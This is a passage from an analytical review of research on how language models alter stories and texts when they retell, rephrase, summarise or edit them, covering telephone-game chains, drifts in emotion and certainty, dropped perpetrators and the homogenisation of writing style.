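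*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, by Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), is the closest recent comparison of people and models on the same stories. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, people read a story for five minutes and then typed as much as they could remember, using the original words where possible. Models given a plain description of the task had near-perfect recall, unlike the people.

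So when a current model omits a detail of a story in its prompt, forgetting is probably not the reason. But Wang and colleagues scored the stories by their overall similarity to the original, which doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. Such a score might barely change if a retelling presented the neighbours' excuse as fact.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models forget as people do, by telling them that human memory is limited or by letting them keep only four short notes. Both methods could bring the scores closer to human ones, but the mistakes remained different. With lists of digits, 87% of the wrong answers from models told to imitate human memory had the right number of digits, compared with 55% for people. Those models typically changed one or two digits in the middle of an otherwise complete list. If they did the same with stories, they would produce complete,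 fluent retellings with a few altered facts, but Wang and colleagues examined such errors only in digits.

Direct evidence from outside storytelling also shows models losing qualifications more often than people do. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared human-written and model-written summaries of the same medical articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, were significantly more likely to overgeneralise than the human-written ones. The neighbours' excuse similarly lost its limiting words but kept its gist.

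Models sometimes change a story more than people do. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), people and AI agents, arranged in networks of 25, selected stories, modified them and passed them on over many rounds. The AI agents retained little of the original stories, while the human-only networks preserved continuity. Breithaupt and colleagues found the reverse, most likely because their participants had to convey a story to the next person, whereas those in the networks were free to make something new of it.

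## Long chains of model retellings and where they end

The ChatGPT chains that repeated earlier experiments with people were mostly three steps long, and every chain for a given story began from the same seed. Testing whether a model's retellings have an attractor requires longer chains and varied seeds.

In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), Perez, Léger and colleagues ran one chain of 50 steps in which the first agent made up a story and each later agent transformed the story it received. Several agents in a row would pass the story on unaltered, and then a few would change it. From step 14 to step 41 the versions stayed similar to one another, which the group took as a possible sign of an attractor. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared early. But one chain isn't enough to distinguish an attractor from a story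 that happened to stop changing much, and the group called its results preliminary.

The group also had ten agents at a time exchange stories for ten rounds. The stories grew more alike, fastest when every agent could read every other agent's story. This happened even when the prompt asked each agent to make up a new story by combining two others.

### Twenty seeds and three tasks

Perez and a partly different team then ran a much larger experiment, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They chose 20 seed texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Six models took part, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, all of them now several generations old. Each model worked on each seed under three different instructions:

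- *Rephrase*: reword the text without modifying its meaning.
- *Take inspiration*: create a new, original text inspired by this one.
- *Continue*: write what comes next, and pass on only the new part.

The team ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination, or 1,800 chains in all. Software scored each text for toxicity (from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), reading difficulty and length.

Only the rephrasing task involves retelling. In a chain of continuations, the third agent never receives the seed. The two freer tasks still show where a model's writing drifts when the source hardly constrains it.

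One seed was an angry message to somebody who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. The writer calls this person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the accusation and the sneering remain, but the insults have become a "lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The writer also now needs "to end our friendship", although in the original the writer denies that the two are friends. When the instruction was to take inspiration, the message became an appeal for authentic connections "infused with love and gratitude". The chain of continuations ended as a farewell to a dead friend, with thanks for a "legacy of kindness and love".

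### Estimating an attractor's position and strength

The team measured attraction with a straight line. For each model, task and property, they plotted 100 chains, with the seed's score on the horizontal axis and the score after 50 steps on the vertical axis. They then fitted the line

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

where *I* is the intercept and *s* the slope. If *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, the average chain ends where it began. If *s* is 0, every chain is expected to end at the same score, whatever its seed.

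The attractor's position is the score *x* that the line leaves unchanged. Solving *x* = *I* + *sx* gives *x* = *I*/(1 − *s*). The attractor's strength is 1 − |*s*|, which ranges from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the seed makes no difference).

In an invented case for positivity, *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, so the position is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. A gloomy seed that scores −0.6 should end its chain at 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.28. A new 50-step chain that starts from that final text should end at 0.456, and a third chain, started from the end of the second, at 0.491. Each chain closes 80% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

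The worked example of the bus driver's hesitation used the same formula with a slope of 0.65, but that slope described a single retelling, while the slope of 0.2 here describes 50. If the pull is equally strong at every step, each retelling closes only about 3% of the gap. The gloomy seed would rise from −0.6 to about −0.565 in its first retelling, and a reader who compared the two texts would probably notice no difference.

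The method gives an attractor position for any slope between −1 and 1, and all the conditions produced such a slope, so finding a theoretical attractor in every condition means little. The attractor's strength is more informative. The calculation also assumes that chains keep moving. If the gloomy text reached 0.28 after ten steps and then stayed there, the formula would still predict 0.5. The team checked for this by comparing positions estimated from the first ten steps with the texts after 50, and judged the match good by eye.

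A single fitted position can also be misleading, because positivity in the two Llama models split into two clusters and the fitted position may lie between them, where few texts end up. Some of the apparent attraction comes from the scoring. The positivity software rates words from a fixed list, so an extreme score partly reflects accidents of wording that any paraphrase would remove. Removing them flattens the line even for a model without any bias. This should affect all the tasks to some extent, so comparisons between tasks are more reliable than the individual estimates.

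### Where the chains went

The pull was stronger in tasks that gave the model more freedom. With 95% probability, its strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for continuing a text than for rephrasing it, and 0.04 to 0.24 higher for taking inspiration than for rephrasing. These tasks differ in more than freedom, so the team also told Llama 3 8B to take inspiration from a text while making changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". The pull again grew with the freedom allowed, except for length, which such an instruction doesn't really constrain.

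Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Most of this evidence must come from the five social media comments, since news articles and scientific abstracts are rarely abusive. Repeating the experiment with 100 seeds on Llama 3 8B gave similar estimates.

Positivity depended on the task. Rephrasing mostly preserved the original spread of positive and negative texts. The attractors for the two freer tasks were more positive, by between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale spanning two points. This fits the prediction of emotional payoff, but the score covers the whole text rather than its ending, and a text can be cheerful without resolving anything.

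The team also compared two instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The tuned versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. Their chains moved more strongly toward low toxicity, but settled at nearly the same levels of toxicity and positivity as those of the base versions. If that holds for other models, tuning alone doesn't explain why free chains drift toward cheerful text. The team suspects that developers had already filtered the training data.

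A model's output after one retelling can be a poor guide to its output after many. When the models wrote new texts inspired by earlier ones, Mistral 7B's writing was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Chains that alternated between the two models often, but not always, ended between the attractors each model reached alone.

### Settling on a wording

A chain's positivity score can level off while its sentences keep changing. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tracked the exact wording in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They had four models rephrase the first sentences of books, film scripts and news articles 50 times in a row. "Markovian" means that each output depends only on the sentence just before it.

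How a chain behaved depended heavily on how the model picked its words. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same sentence normally gets the same paraphrase, and the chain loops once a sentence recurs. Chains typically settled on a single sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen 2.5 alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

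With sampling, which picks tokens partly by chance, chains kept changing for longer and produced many more distinct sentences. Longer seeds generally gave more variety too. When Geng and colleagues used whole paragraphs, exact repeats were rare within 50 steps, although individual sentences often came back. Alternating between two prompts or two models added variety but didn't eliminate the repeats.

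A chain of retellings can stop changing without having been drawn to an attractor. Qwen's cycle includes the seed, so a different seed could have a different cycle, in which case the chain would have lost nothing. Llama's cycle never returns to the seed and permanently loses the "we" who begins. In a story told by a participant, that would remove one of the people involved.

### A hundred steps of passing on what matters

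Ghafouri and Ferrara used longer chains and a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave each agent a text that supposedly came from another AI agent and told it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". Each condition had 100 chains of 100 steps. Finally, they asked the model to share the result with a human reader.

The first of five studies started its chains with an invented 195-word news article about a city called Riverside, which plans to renovate three libraries. The article contained 26 facts and other details that the researchers could track. On average, 8.8 of these remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. Two-thirds of the details had disappeared within 20 steps, and the chains changed little after that. Writing for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

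The city's name survived in every chain, and the City Council in half of them. Sums of money and quantities also lasted well, and people's names moderately well. Hedges, quotations and percentages mostly disappeared, with half of the hedges gone after one step. This ranking comes from one article with one place name, two hedges and two quotations, so it may partly reflect how central each detail was to the story. For example, an agent asked for the important parts would be unlikely to leave out the name of the city renovating its libraries.

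Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression, in which the model deletes information without replacing it, but the final text they printed for human readers also changes and adds details. In the original, a councilman who voted against the library project warns of cost overruns and cites a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. The retelling omits the councilman and presents his warning as a fact about the library project. It applies the parks project's figure to the library, which it says faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". It also dates the start of construction to January 2024, a year that appears nowhere in the source.

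The second study used ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to absurdly certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, their scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and converged on about 4.4. The gap between the more hedged half and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. Treating the two halves as points on a line gives a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92. So these chains made hedged claims firmer and toned down overly certain ones.

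Chains that ended in a similar, moderately confident tone could still lead a reader to opposite conclusions. One began with a hedged seed that called any effect of sweeteners on weight hypothetical. It ended as a report that, according to recent research, people typically make up the saved calories later in the day. Another began with an assertive seed that called weight loss certain, and ended as a plain statement that sweeteners help people manage their weight.

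Two further studies examined how disagreement survives retelling. In one, the original text presented three perspectives on data privacy held by different people. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three remained on average, and the proportion of texts that acknowledged any trade-off had dropped from 100% to 59%. The retellings tended to replace "some observers suggest" with numbered lists of considerations, which turned a dispute between people into a feature of the topic. The other study used texts with four competing arguments about a policy. The two arguments that people usually find persuasive kept 25% of their key terms, and the two weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. These counts rely on keywords, so a good paraphrase could register as a loss.

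### Which emotions survived

For the fifth study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle. The versions ranged from emotionally flat to overwhelmed. Another language model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7 before and after the 100 steps.

| Original post | Intensity at the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
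| Purely factual | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mildly pleased | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Excited, with mixed feelings | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Thrilled and terrified | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Shaking and crying happy tears | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All the posts became calmer, and the two most intense ones lost more than three points each, but the posts did not converge on one level. The thrilled post finished below the mildly pleased one, and its overall tone fell from clearly positive (5.89 out of 7) to slightly negative (3.01). There was only one post at each level, so this could easily be a quirk of the thrilled post's text.

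Five other posts each expressed a single strong emotion. After the chain, the rating model named the emotion that best described each text:

| Emotion in the original | Still dominant after 100 steps | After the version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

As agents passed the text along, anxiety, anger and joy persisted. Most hopeful posts turned joyful. Disgust almost disappeared, and 61% of the disgusted posts had become mainly hopeful by step 100. The original post condemns the company's "absolute moral bankruptcy" and mentions an escape to a new job. A retelling that dropped the condemnation and kept the escape would look hopeful even if no agent had added hope.

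The largest change came at the last step, when a single instruction to write for a human reader affected anxiety more than the previous hundred steps had. After that step, 55% of the anxious posts and 37% of the angry ones counted as mainly hopeful.

The rating model had to choose one of the five emotions, with no option for "none", so it might have counted a bland notice about a new job as hope. Separate ratings of tone, which allowed a neutral answer, help to check this. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the anxious posts rose from 2.55 to 5.14, so they did become positive. The angry posts rose from 2.24 to 3.67, slightly below neutral.

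### What human readers made of the results

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Participants read either the original or a version that had gone through 100 steps and the rewrite for humans. All rows except the first show average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Text and question | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Library article: correct answers out of four | 3.24 | 1.69 |
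| Hedged sweetener text: is it convincing? | 3.28 | 4.32 |
| Assertive sweetener text: do you trust it? | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Data privacy: does it present perspectives fairly? | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Controversial campus speaker: are both sides presented fairly? | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Factual job post: does it feel genuine? | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Overwhelmed job post: does it feel genuine? | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Correct answers about the library article fell from 81% to 42%. Most readers of the retelling still knew the cost (78%) and the level of public support (88%). Only 2% gave the number of new jobs and 1% identified the councilman who had objected, because the text they read left out both details. They rated the information as less sufficient, but their support for the project did not change significantly.

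The sweetener results look more alarming because people trusted the retold versions more than the originals, but the originals were deliberately odd. One calls sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and another calls its results "certain and beyond question". Any competent editor would have made them more credible. A fairer test would start from a well-written text whose caution was justified by the evidence.

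The emotional posts failed in a way readers could notice. The overwhelmed post became a message that "the user is relocating to Seattle" with a mix of excitement and anxiety. The retelling of the factual post was worse. It turned the author's last day at the old job, March 15, into the start date of the new one, and it added a search for housing near a light rail line, though the source included no such search. It reads as though each agent had mistaken the post for a customer's request that somebody needed to act on.

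Every figure in the table comes from one retold version of each text, so another chain from the same seed might have given different results. The experiment also had no group that read a human summary of the same length. Readers of any 50-word version of the library article would have missed many of the same facts.

### What the prompt says about accuracy

The instructions in these experiments ranged from preserving the meaning to writing something new. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, argues that such instructions can produce the result that researchers report as a discovery. One of the audit's six requirements, minimal control, rules out instructions that steer a model toward or away from the behaviour under study.

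The audit tested this on a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The rerun used GPT-3.5 and started five chains from each of 20 seed texts, for 100 chains per condition. One condition kept the original instruction, another dropped it, and a third asked the agents to be as inaccurate as possible.

Without the request for accuracy, the messages lost their similarity to the seed significantly faster. The estimated difference was 0.011, apparently per step, which would add up to roughly 0.15 over the chain on a scale where identical texts score 1. Surprisingly, saying nothing about accuracy had much the same effect as asking for inaccuracy. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.079), although this doesn't prove the two are equivalent.

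*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the high fidelity in the original experiment was an artefact of the prompt. This objection is fair if the chains are meant to show how rumours spread among people, who are seldom told to be accurate. It is weaker if the question is how models change a text, because the audit itself exempts studies of machine behaviour from its requirements, and a user who wants a faithful retelling may well ask for accuracy. Its objection that *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* used agents without memories also matters little for that question, since many real pipelines have no memory either.

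The rerun still limits how far anyone can generalise from a chain. Perez's team had tried five phrasings of each instruction and found similar attractors, but every version of the rephrasing prompt told the model to keep the meaning. Changing what a request asks for can matter a great deal, even though rewording it seems to matter little. The rerun measured only how far the messages drifted, not in which direction, so it doesn't show whether asking for accuracy changes where a chain ends or only how long it takes to get there.

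### Does muted emotion contradict emotional payoff?

Taken alone, the job posts seem to count against the prediction that retellings gain an emotional payoff. A post by somebody crying happy tears lost its excitement, which a model that favoured moving stories would be expected to keep. But in the freer tasks of Perez's team, an angry message ended in gratitude, and positivity generally rose.

These experiments used different models, seeds and measures, so comparing one with the other proves little, but comparisons within each suggest that the task affects the emotional tone. Perez's team gave the same models the same 20 seeds and got more positive endings when the instruction allowed more invention. Ghafouri and Ferrara took the text at the end of each chain and changed little besides the intended reader, and most of the anxiety disappeared. The likeliest explanation is that a request to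 pass on important information leads models to report plainly, whereas a request to write for a person leads them to reassure. If so, the emotional attractor for retellings depends on the kind of request.

Hostility weakened under most instructions. Toxicity fell to almost nothing, disgust disappeared, and even careful rephrasing softened the insults in the angry message. Warmer feelings replaced the hostility in some cases but not others. A text that no longer condemns anyone may also have lost its wrongdoer, which would make the story morally tidier by removing the wrong instead of punishing it. The evidence for this is indirect, since the researchers scored feelings and not blame, and anger at the former employer lasted through 94% of the chains until the model wrote for a human.

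None of the seeds was well suited to testing for a payoff. The post about moving to Seattle and the article about libraries have no tension for an ending to resolve. A better test would send the bus story through two sets of chains that differed only in the intended reader, and score the last few sentences separately from the rest. If the teenager stayed silent in the chains written for machines but wrote a letter of thanks in those written for people, the intended reader would be the cause.

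## Single rewrites of real events and human texts

A person who asks a chatbot to retell an article usually reads its first rewrite. Park and colleagues studied such single rewrites using news articles, because these usually state who did what to whom and anyone can compare a retelling with the original.

### Two thousand articles, each retold twice

The study used 2,000 English-language articles from seven regions, published between 2014 and 2026. About a quarter covered neutral subjects such as trade or sport, and the rest ranged from fraud and natural disasters to massacres. Language models rewrote each article as a summary at 55% of its length and as a story told by one of twelve narrators: a victim, survivor, perpetrator, rescuer, witness, bereaved relative, neighbour, descendant, journalist, historian, investigator or neutral observer. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude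 Haiku 4.5 each wrote some of the stories, and the main comparison is between each story and the same model's summary. Claude declined 72 of the story requests, and the other two models declined two in total.

The two models that had not written a text then judged it against the article. They looked for the three accountability distortions (a vanished actor, a faded cause, and a swap of perpetrator and victim) and for three broader changes. For each change they found, they also decided whether the narrator warranted it, under the rule that no narrator can warrant a change to who did what to whom or to what caused what. They judged about a third of all the changes to be warranted, including more than half of the omissions but fewer than 4% of the faded causes.

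The table shows how often the judges found each type of unwarranted change, averaged over the three judges.

| Change | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| The agent of a harmful act disappears | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| A stated cause becomes a mere sequence of events | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Perpetrator and victim swap places | 0% | 1.2% |
| An attributed claim becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Substantive content is missing | 43.7% | 32.9% |
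| New facts or judgements appear | 41.7% | 54.6% |

Vanished actors were about six times as common in stories as in summaries, and faded causes were seven times as common. The judges differed greatly in strictness, but both found this gap. They agreed on an accountability distortion in 6.4% of stories and only 0.4% of summaries. Even for neutral news, at least one judge found one in 23.5% of stories, compared with 6.0% of summaries.

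Park and colleagues conclude that the freedom of the task produces the gap. That is plausible, but the stories were also shorter than the summaries. They averaged 194 words, because the prompt asked for about 200, while the summaries averaged 304. If 304 words is 55% of an article, the typical article had about 550 words, and the stories were only 35% as long. A writer who has to cut that much may well drop a "because". The story prompt also asked for a style vivid enough for four storyboard images, a requirement left over from an earlier project, and a series of pictures shows what happened next more easily than why. The same prompt told the models not to invent facts, yet the judges found invented facts in more than half of the stories. Comparing summaries and stories of equal length would show how much of the gap is due to freedom.

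### How an agent vanishes in the active voice

One article reports the arrest of a man in Cagliari, Italy, who "persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her". In the story that GPT wrote for a neutral observer, the man invites the woman over to discuss their past relationship. The story continues, "As the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault."

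That passage is entirely in the active voice, but the man is the grammatical subject only of the invitation, and the conversation is the subject of the assault. The story keeps the article's caution about whether the crime took place by calling the assault "alleged", but it no longer states who allegedly committed it. Both judges called this a vanished actor and held that the choice of narrator didn't justify it. Most readers will still work out that the man is meant.

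Counting passives would not catch this. Passives made up 13.5% of the predicates in the articles, 11.4% in the summaries and 6.5% in the stories, so by that measure the stories were the clearest of the three. (Checking each claim against the article also misses many of these changes, because nothing in the passage contradicts the source.)

There is good evidence that such wording affects readers. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) found that American television news uses sentence structures that obscure responsibility more often when police kill someone than when civilians do. In an online experiment, people who saw this language were less likely to hold the officer morally responsible or to demand a penalty. Besides passives, the structures included nouns that stand for acts, such as "assault", and verbs without an object, such as "escalated". The Cagliari story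 uses both. Human journalists evidently write this way too. Park and colleagues did not have people rewrite the same articles, so we can't tell whether models do it more than people.

### Which way the blame moves

For each unwarranted accountability distortion, the judges recorded whose responsibility it affected and in which direction. Where it affected the perpetrator's, 548 judgements were that the change lightened responsibility and 265 that it increased it. The lenient share is therefore 67.4%. The direction depended on the narrator, as these seven of the twelve show:

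| Narrator | Lightened | Increased |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 35 | 2 |
| Rescuer | 67 | 14 |
| Perpetrator | 165 | 72 |
| Journalist | 21 | 14 |
| Victim | 65 | 58 |
| Investigator | 10 | 11 |
| Bereaved family | 30 | 44 |

The lenient share is still 66% without the perpetrators' own accounts, which supply 237 of the 813 judgements, so those accounts alone do not explain the overall tilt. The neutral observer was the most lenient narrator, and Park and colleagues found that increases clearly predominated only for the bereaved family. A model told to sound neutral may avoid accusing anybody, which is not neutral when the article reports an accusation.

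The figures for single narrators are uncertain because each article had only one narrator. Both judges could also report the same passage, so the 37 judgements may come from far fewer than 37 stories.

The choice of categories also biases the result towards leniency, because removing an agent or cutting a causal link usually reduces somebody's responsibility. A retelling of the bus story that wrongly made the skipped check the cause of the breakdown would increase the driver's responsibility, but the judges would have to class that as a new fact, and the 67.4% excludes new facts. The figure covers only cases where a model alters responsibility that the article had stated, so it doesn't measure whether the stories make perpetrators look better overall.

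### Disagreement over what a narrator warrants

Pairs of judges disagreed about accountability distortions 65.9% of the time in cases that implicated a perpetrator, compared with 2.7% in all other cases. The first rate is high in itself, but part of the gap comes from the method. The judges named a target only for distortions they had detected, so at least one judge had detected a distortion in every case in the first group, while the second group includes all the cases where both judges found none.

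The judges could agree on a distortion but disagree about its effect. In one story, a victim describes an attack with malware called Retadup. Claude and GPT both found a faded cause and rated it unwarranted. Claude judged that the change increased the perpetrator's responsibility, while GPT found no effect on anyone's responsibility.

Three of the researchers then relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had split. In 32 cases, the judges had disagreed about whether there was a distortion, and the researchers were unanimous on 13 of them. In the other 18, the judges had disagreed about whether the narrator warranted the change. The researchers were unanimous on two of them, and their agreement was slightly below chance (a kappa of −0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher called 15 of the 18 changes warranted, while another called 12 of them unwarranted.

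These three people had helped design the test, so their disagreement is a serious problem for the idea of a warranted departure. They had deliberately picked difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that the labels are unreliable in general. But a rate of "unwarranted" omissions depends heavily on who judges what is warranted. The rates for vanished actors and faded causes depend less on the judge, because under the test's rules no narrator can warrant them.

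The team released its material as a dataset, ReTold-2k. It contains the stories, summaries, prompts, refusals and 94,812 judgements, of which 911 are contested, and it keeps each judge's verdict separate. It links to the articles instead of including them because they are under copyright. These records should be a useful starting point for studying whether invented additions raise or lower a perpetrator's responsibility.

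All three models were small, inexpensive members of their families. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on the largest models.

### Claims that become firmer

A retelling that turns "police said" into plain fact hides the claim's source and makes the claim sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* measures certainty directly, using 397 sentences that state scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, 400 of which contained a hedge such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones as if for the *New York Times*, and simplified the radiology ones for patients.

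GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its source, without being told which was which, and chose the one that expressed more certainty or called it a tie. To check its judgments, the researchers had 129 people make similar comparisons. People often disagreed about certainty, but the model's judgments correlated with the consensus better than the average person's did (0.47 against 0.34).

One report lists chronic lung disease as a possible cause, among others, of extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3's paraphrase gives the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase could start treating the wrong condition.

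The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences when only paraphrasing them, and 44% to 75% when writing news. Journalists' own reports of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 23.9% of cases, but this comparison is loose because the journalists had other information and other aims. For the medical sentences, the models' rates ranged from 12.5% to 38.3%.

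Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The exceptions matter, though. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were about balanced on scientific sentences, and Llama lowered the certainty of medical sentences more often than it raised it. Larger models also differed in direction when they wrote science news:

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
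|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

So a user can expect even a large model to alter the certainty of many sentences, but the likely direction depends on the model.

The change in certainty also depends on the source, since there is little room to strengthen a confident claim or weaken a heavily hedged one. *From 'May' to 'Is'* allowed for this by comparing equal numbers of hedged and confident sentences. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the hedged scientific sentences firmer and weakened 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts on sweeteners also moved toward the middle from both extremes.

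Results for whole documents were broadly similar. In 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers had not checked this version of their measure against people's judgements. When a model paraphrased its own output five times, most of the change in the scientific sentences came at the first step. In the medical sentences, the change kept growing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain doubled from 20% to 40%.

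When the models were told to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and invent nothing, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced. This removed most of the systematic error, but about 40% of the scientific sentences still changed in certainty.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* supports the general finding with a different measure. It tests whether 4,900 summaries by ten models claim more than the studies they describe. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. When compared with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of overgeneralising.

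### What happens to essays that need only a little editing

Editing a text should change it less than retelling it, and correcting its grammar should not change its meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised them in response to an expert's comments. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) revised the same first drafts under five different instructions, with and without the expert's comments, so their revisions can be compared with the writers' own.

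The researchers converted each draft to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region that contained no student essays.

The grammar instruction produced a much smaller version of this shift. With one embedding, the shift averaged between 0.010 and 0.013 when the models saw only the essay, but 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini when they also saw the expert's comments. Many of those comments concerned claims and evidence, which conflicted with the request to fix the grammar, so the larger shifts may reflect the models responding to both.

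Abdulhai and colleagues also report large changes from what they call minimal edits, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is not a request for minimal edits. Measured with a second embedding, this prompt moved essays by 0.24 to 0.35 for Gemini and GPT-5 mini, while the grammar prompt moved them by about 0.04 and 0.05. The wording of the request therefore made a large difference, and a user who wants only corrections does fairly well to ask for only those.

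A small average shift can hide a serious error. One student wrote that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In Claude's grammar edit, which drops the "perhaps", the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Claude reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the sentence no longer makes sense.

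The models' general revisions also made the essays more emotional, both positively and negatively. Words with positive associations rose by 37% to 54% and words with negative associations by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions usually changed such categories by less than 5%. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. This may matter for stories about real events, because a person who appears only as "I" or "we" can disappear with the pronoun.

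*Voice Under Revision* (2026) finds the same loss of first-person wording and contractions in model rewrites of personal narratives. In one narrative, a school-leaver describes in long, breathless sentences how a relationship ended by phone. The model keeps the claim that they parted on good terms and puts the pain in a short sentence of its own: "Even so, I am absolutely broken." The rewrite keeps the facts and the strong wording, but makes the writer sound much more composed.

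### Less difference between one writer and another

If many texts move toward the same style, they should also become more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They first tracked about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts from 2018 onward. In all three, the complexity of the writing varied less from text to text after ChatGPT's release. Other changes in those years could also have caused this, so they ran an experiment. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with prompts such as "Rephrase the following text".

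The researchers scored complexity by averaging five measures, including the variety of words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21% to 50%, with one clear exception: when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

The strength of the pull can be estimated from the straight-line formula for attractors. If each rewritten text has a score of *I* + *s* × its original score, the variance after rewriting is *s*² times the variance before. A 21% fall in variance gives *s* = √0.79, or 0.89, and a 50% fall gives *s* = √0.50, or 0.71. A single rewrite would therefore close between 11% and 29% of the gap between a text and the common style. Rewriting probably also adds some random variation, in which case the pull must be stronger.

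By the researchers' measures, the meaning hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means identical, 87% of the rewrites had a similarity to the original above 0.95. But a rewrite can score high even if it leaves out who performed an action. In one of the Reddit stories, the narrator is strapped to a chair, pulls at the straps and hears them creak. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the passage in an academic style, the restraints "produced a faint squeak during attempted movement", with no mention of who tried to move. The request for academic prose explains the change, though the model was also told not to alter the meaning.

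Sourati and colleagues then trained software to guess writers' traits from their original texts and applied it to the rewrites. It became less accurate and more often classified the writers as older, male and Democrats, with stronger moral concerns and less empathy. The moral result concerns how the writer comes across, so it isn't evidence of moral tidiness, in which people in the text get what they deserve.

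### Does softened blame make a story tidier?

In the Cagliari story the assault remains but the person responsible is less distinct, so the blame is less clear, and nothing else about the story is tidier. Cutting a causal link has the same effect. At first sight, the lenient stories therefore count against the prediction of moral tidiness.

They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the judges could record that a story left out an actor only where the article had named one. No category covers the opposite change, in which the article leaves the culprit open and the story supplies one. In the worked example with two versions, this would be like counting how often "acted at once" became "hesitated" but not how often "hesitated" became "acted at once".

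There are signs that rewriting can also make blame clearer. The judges found attributed claims turned into plain fact in about a third of the stories and nearly half of the summaries, far more often than they found vanished actors. An accusation stated as fact assigns blame more clearly, possibly to an innocent person. The general rise in certainty has the same effect. But Park and colleagues do not report how many of the claims were accusations, so we can't compare the two tendencies.

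A story can also become tidier by leaving out the wrongdoing, as in a bus story that never mentions the engine check. Under the judges' definitions, this would be an omission, because an actor counts as vanished only if the harmful act stays in the text. The 67.4% figure therefore does not include the form of leniency that best fits the prediction.

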